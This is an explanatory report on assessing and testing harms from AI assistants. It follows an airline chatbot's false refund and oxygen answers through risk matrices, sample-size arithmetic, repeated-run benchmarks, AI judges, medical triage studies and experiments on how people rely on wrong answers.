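Some methods produce a single number. In *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit*, from the US policy organisation SCSP, the user multiplies a severity score by a likelihood score and can then average the results within each category. Suppose the airline gives the oxygen injury 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, which makes 10. If it then adds a second physical harm, a sore back from carrying a bag the assistant wrongly allowed, and scores that at 2, the category average falls to 6 even though the airline has identified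 more harm. SCSP also allows weighted sums and averages, and a sum would at least avoid this result.

A short profile of each harm takes up little more room than a score and is much more useful:

| | False refund rule | False oxygen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 36 people a month, plausibly 8 to 73 | One serious injury in 3.5 years, plausibly far more or less often |
| Typical loss | $400 | Hospital treatment, disability or death |
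| Can the airline undo it? | Yes, by paying | Often not |
| Others affected | Relatives who share the cost | Passengers and crew, if the flight diverts |
| Vulnerability | Many are grieving and in a hurry | All depend on oxygen |

### Risk matrices

Many companies use a *risk matrix*, a grid with frequency on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high, usually with a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, describes four faults:

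- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. Very different risks land in the same cell.
- **Errors.** A smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.
- **Poor use of resources.** The ratings are not enough to show where money would reduce risk the most.
- **Ambiguity.** Two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to interpret the categories for themselves.

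The second fault is worst when more severe harms are less frequent, as they usually are. Suppose a matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 as low, because both scores are low, and a hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 as medium, because its severity is high. But severity times frequency is 0.14 for the first hazard and only 0.035 for the second, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. Cox shows that if most hazards follow this pattern, a team could do better by choosing at random.

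Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. More serious infections were indeed rarer. The "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold, which confirms the first fault. But reversals between low and medium appeared only after the researchers added four invented data points that fitted the trend. They concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them. That seems about right, since the main benefit of a matrix is that it prompts discussion.

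Their measure also has a weakness. They counted HIV as 10,000 times as severe as TT virus, which is in their mildest class. But TT virus was 300,000 times as common among donors, so multiplying frequency by severity makes TT virus 30 times as great a risk as HIV. Few patients would agree, and anyone who disagrees must think either that HIV is much more than 10,000 times as bad or that multiplying is the wrong way to compare the two.

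Another limitation may matter more for an AI assistant with many users. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard under which risks in a matrix can't be added up, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. A $400 loss could therefore stay rated "low" indefinitely, even if it happened to thirty-six people a month. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the categories with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions. The airline's estimate of 8 to 73 people a month is a simple example. Unlike a colour, it can be added to other losses, and later evidence can prove it wrong.

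### Does multiplying fail at massive scale?

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft argues that ranking risks by impact times likelihood "doesn't work for massively scaled systems", because a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day worldwide. Microsoft says that multiplying a high impact by a tiny likelihood creates "false comfort".

In the largest systems, even a very rare failure can happen many times a day. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* cites a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, so a one-in-a-million failure would have happened 2,600 times a day. At the airline, which has 200,000 conversations a month, it would happen about once every five months.

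But the false comfort comes largely from measuring likelihood per interaction. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability that one interaction causes harm can be tiny while the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is high. The oxygen injury happens in about one of every 8.3 million conversations with the airline's assistant. That sounds negligible, but it amounts to a 25% chance of the injury happening within a year. If Microsoft's example counted likelihood per day, the assessor would multiply the impact by 2,600 instead of by a millionth.

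Changing the unit from "per conversation" to "per month" doesn't change how the harms rank, because it multiplies the rate of every harm at the airline by the same 200,000. The monthly figures help a manager see that a harm is too frequent to ignore, but they don't help the manager decide whether to deal with oxygen or refunds first.

To compare refund losses with serious injuries by multiplying, the airline would have to put a price on an injury. Refund losses come to $14,400 a month and injuries to 0.024 a month, so the two are equal if an injury is priced at $600,000. At any lower price, refund losses rank first. Many people would object to letting the ranking depend on such a figure. Gasiola and colleagues describe the general problem as a blind spot, because an extreme harm can be rated minimal if it is unlikely.

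Microsoft's alternative is to set priority by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. Rare, severe failures may go to people for review, while frequent ones need automated controls. This suits the airline quite well, because staff could handle 200 oxygen questions a month, about seven a day, but not 4,000 about refunds. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar *severity-first* approach, in which an assessor sorts cases by severity and estimates probability only for the serious ones. They note that starting with probability would select different cases.

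A strict severity-first rule is also hard to apply, because almost any error could conceivably lead to a death. A passenger who gets the wrong gate number might run for the flight and have a heart attack. If every such possibility outranked refunds, the airline would never get to the 432 people a year who lose $400. So even this approach needs a minimum likelihood, which means estimating how likely each harm is. The airline could put harms that might kill or permanently injure someone on a separate list, drop those that couldn't plausibly happen, and rank all other harms by expected loss. It would still have to decide how much of each kind of risk to accept.

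### What experts believe about overreliance

When data are scarce, researchers sometimes ask experts. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a large *Delphi study*, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 AI risks over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 points across the five severity levels to show how much harm they expected by 2030.

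"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity, but 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more noticeable to people outside the field, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible for a harm made up of many small losses. The experts also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance. One wrote that generative AI is "nearly accurate", so people gradually stop being suspicious and then trust it when it makes a big mistake.

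Saeri and colleagues say that these probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. They add that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including overreliance, a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic safeguards. A catastrophe from overreliance would mean something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 5% figure does not help an airline estimate whether 40% or 80% of its customers act on a wrong refund rule.

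The study's definition is also broader than an airline needs, since it includes emotional dependence on chatbots and criminals who exploit users' trust. The study lists false information that AI systems give out unintentionally as a separate risk, which ranked fifth by severity. A traveller's loss from believing an invented refund rule fits both categories, so it could count as one of the experts' most serious concerns or one of their least serious.

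## Testing for errors under ordinary use

The airline has guessed that its assistant gets 1% to 6% of refund questions wrong. To narrow that range, it has to ask the assistant customers' questions in their own words and count the wrong answers.

*Adversarial testing*, or red teaming, can't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because its testers search for any input that makes the system misbehave. Suppose a tester rewords a question 400 times before an airline's assistant promises a refund on a flight that nobody booked. The airline now knows that this failure is possible and should probably fix it, but it can't conclude that one customer in 400 will get such a promise. Customers don't choose their words to trick the assistant, and a better tester might have succeeded on the tenth try. The airline also needs adversarial testing, because a test of ordinary questions would probably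 never include the wording that succeeded.

### Building the test

Of 1,000 conversations picked at random, about 20 would concern refund rules and one would concern oxygen. The airline should therefore sample by topic, such as 300 refund questions, 300 oxygen questions and 400 about everything else. To get an overall error rate, it then has to weight each topic's error rate by the topic's share of real conversations. If 3% of refund answers, 1% of oxygen answers and 0.5% of the rest are wrong, the test would find 14 errors in 1,000, or 1.4%, but customers would get a wrong answer in only about 0.55% of conversations.

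Published scores depend on the mix of cases tested. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models. Half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent every patient to hospital would have scored 50%.

The best test questions come from trial conversations, call notes and emails, with personal details removed. Staff can then write variants that are vaguer or contain a mistake. For example, a customer who asks "My dad died, can I get something back on my ticket?" has left out whether they have already flown. A customer who asks "Where's the form for the 90-day refund?" is assuming a rule that may no longer exist, and an assistant that just supplies the form confirms that assumption.

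When a customer leaves out the fact that decides the answer, a good assistant asks for it, so the test should allow questions. Testers can script each case with an opening question and some facts that the pretend customer gives only if asked. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested something close to this with 11 models and medical cases that revealed a patient's symptoms in up to three stages. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Most often they told the patient to see a doctor before they knew enough to say so. A limit on answer length may have cut off some questions, but it affected only about 9% of responses.

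Testers should also use the same chat window as customers, with the same document store, filters and hidden instructions. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, changing the instructions raised accuracy on cases suited to self-care from 13% to 30%. Results can also differ between text and voice. *τ-Voice* reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of a set of customer-service tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio. The voice agents ran on different models, so the gap isn't purely due to speech, but an airline that tested only a text model would learn little about how well its phone line works.

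Finally, the scorer should record what a customer would probably do after reading each answer, and what they could lose. Illustrative results might look like this:

| Worst plausible consequence | 300 refund questions | 300 oxygen questions |
|---|---|---|
| None: the answer is correct and complete | 279 | 290 |
| A flaw that wouldn't change what the customer does | 12 | 7 |
| Lost money or a missed trip | 9 | 2 |
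| Serious injury | 0 | 1 |

An overall score of 95% would hide the one wrong answer that could put a passenger in hospital. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the frequency and severity of errors separately. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the test runs, so that a team eager to launch can't decide afterward that whatever results it got are good enough.

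### The dispute over AI triage

*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and *under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. In 2026 researchers disagreed publicly about how often chatbots under-triage, and much of the disagreement came from differences in how they had asked the questions and scored the answers.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it through its web interface (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's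 reassurance. This produced 960 responses. For each, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A for "monitor at home" to D for "go to the emergency department now".

News coverage reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from four cases of either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot recognised the emergency in all 128 responses to four textbook cases, including stroke and anaphylaxis. It also advised 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

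According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people normally give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a related objection about the format of the original prompt, which did not allow clarifying questions, limited the model to the information in the message, and required a letter as the answer. In the first version of their paper, from March, they gave five models 17 scenarios of their own. The models were right 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with patient-style messages. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models scored 25 either way.

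This was good evidence that the answer format can matter a great deal, but weak evidence about ChatGPT Health. The product was unavailable in the researchers' region, so they tested the kind of model underlying it through a programming interface. Language models had written the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction. Every test was a single message, so nobody answered the models' questions. The patient-style condition changed the background instructions as well as the format. Results on the original study's prompts were mixed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every run of the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 runs for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis.

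In October the researchers published a much better test, which gave six models all 60 original cases and changed the question and the answer format separately:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Exam format with a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
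| Patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Performance was now slightly worse with free text in a patient's style than with the exam format, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped their general claim that natural conversation restores it. A physician had compared the patient-style rewrites with the originals and found that 8 of the 60 changed the urgency or content, so the team replaced them. An airline that rewrites its policy questions in customers' language should have a call-centre worker check the rewrites against the originals.

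The answers behind the 50% figure are less alarming than the figure itself. For the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The scorers counted this as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". One physician on the team rated two sampled answers to these cases as appropriate and safe, which is limited evidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, so the dispute is partly about medicine. The design also can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how scorers classified it, because the models wrote new answers for each format.

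Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they faced similar objections during peer review. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and mapping its answers to the four levels. The researchers kept the letters because they made scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. They also argued that real patients give messier information, so the chatbot would be unlikely to do better in practice. That is plausible, but real patients can also answer the chatbot's questions, and neither team tested that.

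The original study still has one big advantage because it tested the product. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal ones. The banner is part of the platform, so a test of the model alone could not have found this fault.

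Later tests mostly report lower rates of under-triage, though they used different cases and models. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots were too cautious. The paper also cites a test of another medical AI, OpenEvidence, which under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded test of patients' respiratory questions from November 2026, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

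None of these figures measures how often a chatbot misses real emergencies. ChatGPT Health did give worryingly relaxed advice about asthma in January, at least when it had to answer by choosing a letter. But the 51.6% figure doesn't apply to emergencies in general, and may not apply to the current product, which OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as building on feedback from early testers.

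### How many questions are enough

If an assistant's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent questions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* questions with no errors, the airline can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*:

| Questions with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong refund answers a month at that limit |
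|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 |

Even a perfect test score gives limited reassurance. The airline's estimate of one serious oxygen injury every 3.5 years assumed a 1% error rate, and a test of 300 oxygen questions, all answered correctly, would barely rule that rate out.

Tests can easily miss rare errors. If the assistant makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). At 200,000 conversations a month, the mistake would happen about 20 times a month. The airline can find some of these errors by testing more heavily where its analysis of causes suggests errors are likely, but it can find others only by sampling live conversations after release.

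When a test does find errors, the same arithmetic makes its estimate of the error rate imprecise. Nine wrong answers to 300 refund questions is an error rate of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 5.6%, which is hardly narrower than the airline's original guess. Halving the range takes about four times as many questions. With 36 wrong answers to 1,200 questions, also 3%, the range is 2.2% to 4.1%.

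All of this assumes the trials are independent, and repeats of one question aren't. Suppose the assistant has an out-of-date page for 1 in 50 refund situations and gets those wrong every time. A test with 300 different situations would almost certainly include at least one of them. A test that asks about 30 situations ten times each also produces 300 answers, but it has a 55% chance of missing the problem.

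Statisticians adjust for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

Effective sample size = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per question − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between repeated answers to the same question is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. At 0.5, ten answers to each of 30 questions give about as much information as 55 independent trials. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent chatbots the same messages three times and found a correlation of 0.97 in the urgency the chatbots recommended. If errors repeat that consistently, the 300 answers give about as much information as 31 independent trials.

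Similar questions cause the same trouble. A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study said that the system hadn't really been tested 960 times if changing the patient's race or sex hardly affected its output. The psychiatric study allowed for such overlap, because its cases came in related groups and every chatbot saw the same ones, and it gives a range of 1.8% to 15.9% around its 5.5% figure. Treating the 415 answers as independent would have given a range of roughly 4% to 8%, greatly overstating the precision. An assessor who sees "thousands of tests" in a report should find out how many different situations they covered.

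### Why each case still needs repeating

Repeating the same test situation adds little to the estimate of how many situations go wrong, but it can reveal that an assistant handles a situation correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. The best-known tests of this kind come from a family of customer-service benchmarks that began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent being tested has rules and tools for tasks such as changing a flight. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database looks as it should.

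Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. For 6 successes in 8 runs and *k* = 2, that is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. The benchmark averages these estimates over all tasks. *Pass^k* is much stricter than *pass@k*, which measures the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts and is of little use to a customer who asks once.

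*Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 61% of the original retail tasks on a single run, but only 25% of them eight times out of eight. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. It was much higher because the model completed some tasks reliably and repeatedly failed others.

Newer models show the same gap on harder tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a similar benchmark called Thinkingbox, with 507 tasks in areas including retail, travel and insurance, and ran each task 20 times:

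| Model | Success on a single run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 perform about equally well on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra is nearly three times as likely to succeed every time a task is repeated. A company that compared them with one run per task would miss this difference. Their failures also call for different remedies. If a model always fails at the same tasks, the company can stop using it for those tasks, but that won't work if it fails at different tasks from one run to the next.

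τ-Knowledge, a newer benchmark in the same family, is set in a bank but is closer to the airline's own problem of finding the right rule among many pages. Barres (2026) reports that the best single-run score on it rose from 25.5% in March to 37.4% in May. Models have improved since, so the airline should test its own assistant and not rely on either figure.

These benchmarks also measure something narrower than harm. In 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the program checks only the records, so an agent that correctly refused a refund and then misinformed the customer about how to appeal would pass. The simulated customers are cooperative and want one fixed thing. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether real customers behave this way.

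The answer key can also be wrong. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of the τ-bench airline and retail tasks, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* bases its main results on a cleaned-up subset of the airline tasks. If professional benchmark builders have to correct their keys, an airline should expect mistakes in its own. Someone from the refunds department should check every expected answer before the test begins.

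### When another model does the scoring

Reading 3,000 answers about airline refunds is tedious, so companies often have a second language model grade them. This works fairly well, but a company has to measure the grading model's mistakes before it can trust the grades.

An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so its verdicts also need to be compared with people's. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran an AI judge three times on each free-text recommendation, and it almost always gave the same verdict. Two people then independently coded 240 of the recommendations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them about 82% of the time, and they agreed with each other about 83% of the time, so the judge was roughly as good as another person and the task was ambiguous.

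Hua and colleagues hid the correct answer from their judge so it couldn't read the expected action into a vague response. Two reviewers checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The more critical reviewer objected mostly to how the judge classified answers that were cut short or began with a question. For the airline, these would include replies that ask whether the customer has already flown.

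Expert review may also show that the fault lies in the standard used to judge the answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two AI judges, which disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style free-text answers. A physician who reviewed 15 contested answers always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but the care the physician would have chosen fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time, so some apparent chatbot errors are cases on which doctors disagree.

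Even a good judge can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong. The judge catches 80% of those but also marks 2% of correct answers as wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 8 real errors and about 20 false ones, so the assistant appears to have an error rate of 2.8%. If people have measured how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the airline can correct for it:

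(0.028 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.01

The correction depends on the accuracy of those two measurements. Staff should read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the ones it passes, sampling a larger share of answers about oxygen than about baggage. They can also add answers with known faults, such as a missing deadline, to see how many the judge catches. If the airline later switches to a different judge, it should have the new one re-mark some old answers. Otherwise, it may conclude that the assistant has got worse when the new judge is just stricter.

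The judge also needs a separate source for the correct rule. If it checks answers against the same document store the assistant uses, it will pass any answer that matches an out-of-date page.

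## Testing whether people rely on wrong answers

An airline that knows how often its assistant gives a wrong refund answer still has to find out what customers do with the answers. A customer may leave out a fact that the right answer depends on, misread a correct answer, or accept a wrong one. Accuracy tests with prepared questions don't detect any of these problems. The estimate that 36 people a month lose money is based on the assumption that 60% of customers act on a wrong refund rule, with a plausible range of 40% to 80%. To narrow that range, the airline has to watch people use the assistant.

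### What happened when people used accurate chatbots

The most thorough experiment on this comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which healthcare service they needed and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best of five services, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

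The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could chat for as long as they liked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which model they had. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models got the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The conversations show where the conditions got lost:

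| A relevant condition appears in... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

In about 29 of every 100 GPT-4o cases, a condition that the model could have named never came up in the conversation. In at least 31 more, the condition came up but the participant didn't include it in the final answer.

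The first loss was partly due to missing information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description, and participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Bean told The New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences", in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

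The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The scoring may exaggerate this loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

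The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. But the groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service, and each chose correctly in roughly 43% of cases. The choice of service matters more for a harm assessment, because a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind still sees a doctor. The experiment is strong evidence that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well its users will do, but it is not evidence that the chatbots sent people to worse care than a web search would have.

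Two cheaper kinds of test predicted these results poorly. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right service either every time or never. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing a service, and did not predict which ones people would find hard when naming conditions. An airline that tests its assistant only on simulated customers could easily misjudge how real customers will do with it.

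### Whether newer models would change the result

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now very old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a current model.

The closest newer trial is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described their own symptoms. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant later reported getting from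 a clinician.

This suggests that a company can recover much of the first loss by making its assistant ask questions. The trial provides no evidence about the second, because it had no group without AI and did not measure what participants decided to do. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model now.

Newer models don't necessarily give better advice, even on their own. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, a February 2026 test of 22 models, found no overall improvement from older to newer versions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the respiratory study in which GPT-5.5 did best, concludes that its results do not establish that patients can safely use such models unsupervised.

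### How to measure reliance

*Reliance* is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. A traveller with ten minutes to book might doubt the assistant and still follow its advice.

Surveys are a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, an experiment from November 2026, found that people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (a correlation of 0.425). Much of the evidence on health chatbots has this weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field,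 found that research on whether people follow chatbots' advice relied largely on what they said they would do.

The two simplest measures are the share of wrong outputs that people accept and the share of right outputs that they reject. Neither reveals whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this with two ratios that compare people's answers before and after the advice. The figures here are illustrative:

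| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 45 of 60, or 75% |
| Underreliance rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 24 of 240, or 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | People who switch to the right answer ÷ people who were wrong at first and got right advice | 70 of 100, or 0.7 |
| Relative self-reliance | People who keep the right answer ÷ people who were right at first and got wrong advice | 20 of 50, or 0.4 |

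In the last two rows, 30 people keep a mistake that the AI could have corrected, and another 30 give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

An assessor should report the two ratios separately, because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. A combined score can also give a false impression of progress. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased how often people relied on the AI appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had made people a little more willing to follow the AI without helping them spot its errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them,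 and the difference was not significant.

People can be better off following the AI even when their self-reliance ratio is low. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a belief about a refund rule, 600 of them are wrong, and the assistant is right 97% of the time regardless of what they believe. With the ratios above, the assistant corrects about 407 people (600 × 0.97 × 0.7) and misleads about 7 (400 × 0.03 × 0.6). Most customers are sensible to follow it, but the seven it misleads still lose money, and the benefit to other customers doesn't compensate them.

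Both ratios require people to have an answer before they see the AI's. That works for a call-centre worker who knows most of the rules, but many customers ask the assistant because they don't know the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the usual measures were designed for systems that give a single label, such as "approve" or "reject". A chatbot can give an answer that is partly right, and it can influence someone gradually over several messages.

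One proposal is to record whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, plant errors in controlled studies, and check later whether users achieved what they wanted. It would define overreliance as relying on the AI and not getting the desired result. This definition is useful where no answer is clearly correct, but it wrongly includes people who were just unlucky, such as a traveller who follows good advice and misses a flight because of a traffic jam.

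### An experiment with planted errors

In a *planted-error test*, researchers deliberately make an AI system give some wrong answers and see who accepts them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, each with a short justification.

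The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of them in a control group without the chatbot. The others opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because the wrong answers were ones that people often come up with by themselves. The control group got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, so access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People opened the chat 52.8% of the time. If the faulty answers affected accuracy only when they did, the drop in those cases was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is still a large effect, and the study needed a control group to separate it from mistakes people would have made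 anyway.

Laboratory puzzles are also very different from decisions about health or money. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that people treated AI as a provisional guide to their symptoms, not as a substitute for a doctor. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants also used AI to judge how urgent their symptoms were. Someone who relies on a wrong answer that a symptom can wait may never see a doctor who would correct it.

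### A test for the airline

The airline could adapt this design to its false refund rule:

1. Recruit people who book their own flights, including some who rarely use chatbots. The airline's engineers would be a poor substitute because they know how these systems fail.
2. Give participants a situation instead of a question, and let them write to the assistant in their own words. For example, a parent has died abroad, and they have to get to the funeral for as little money as possible.
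3. Randomly assign 150 people to an assistant that gives the correct refund rule, 150 to one that gives a false rule in the same style, and 150 to a control group with the airline's website and phone line but no assistant. The false rule should be an error that turned up in accuracy testing.
4. Mix the planted error with other tasks that have correct answers. If half of the answers are wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people may become more suspicious than real customers, who would see far fewer errors.
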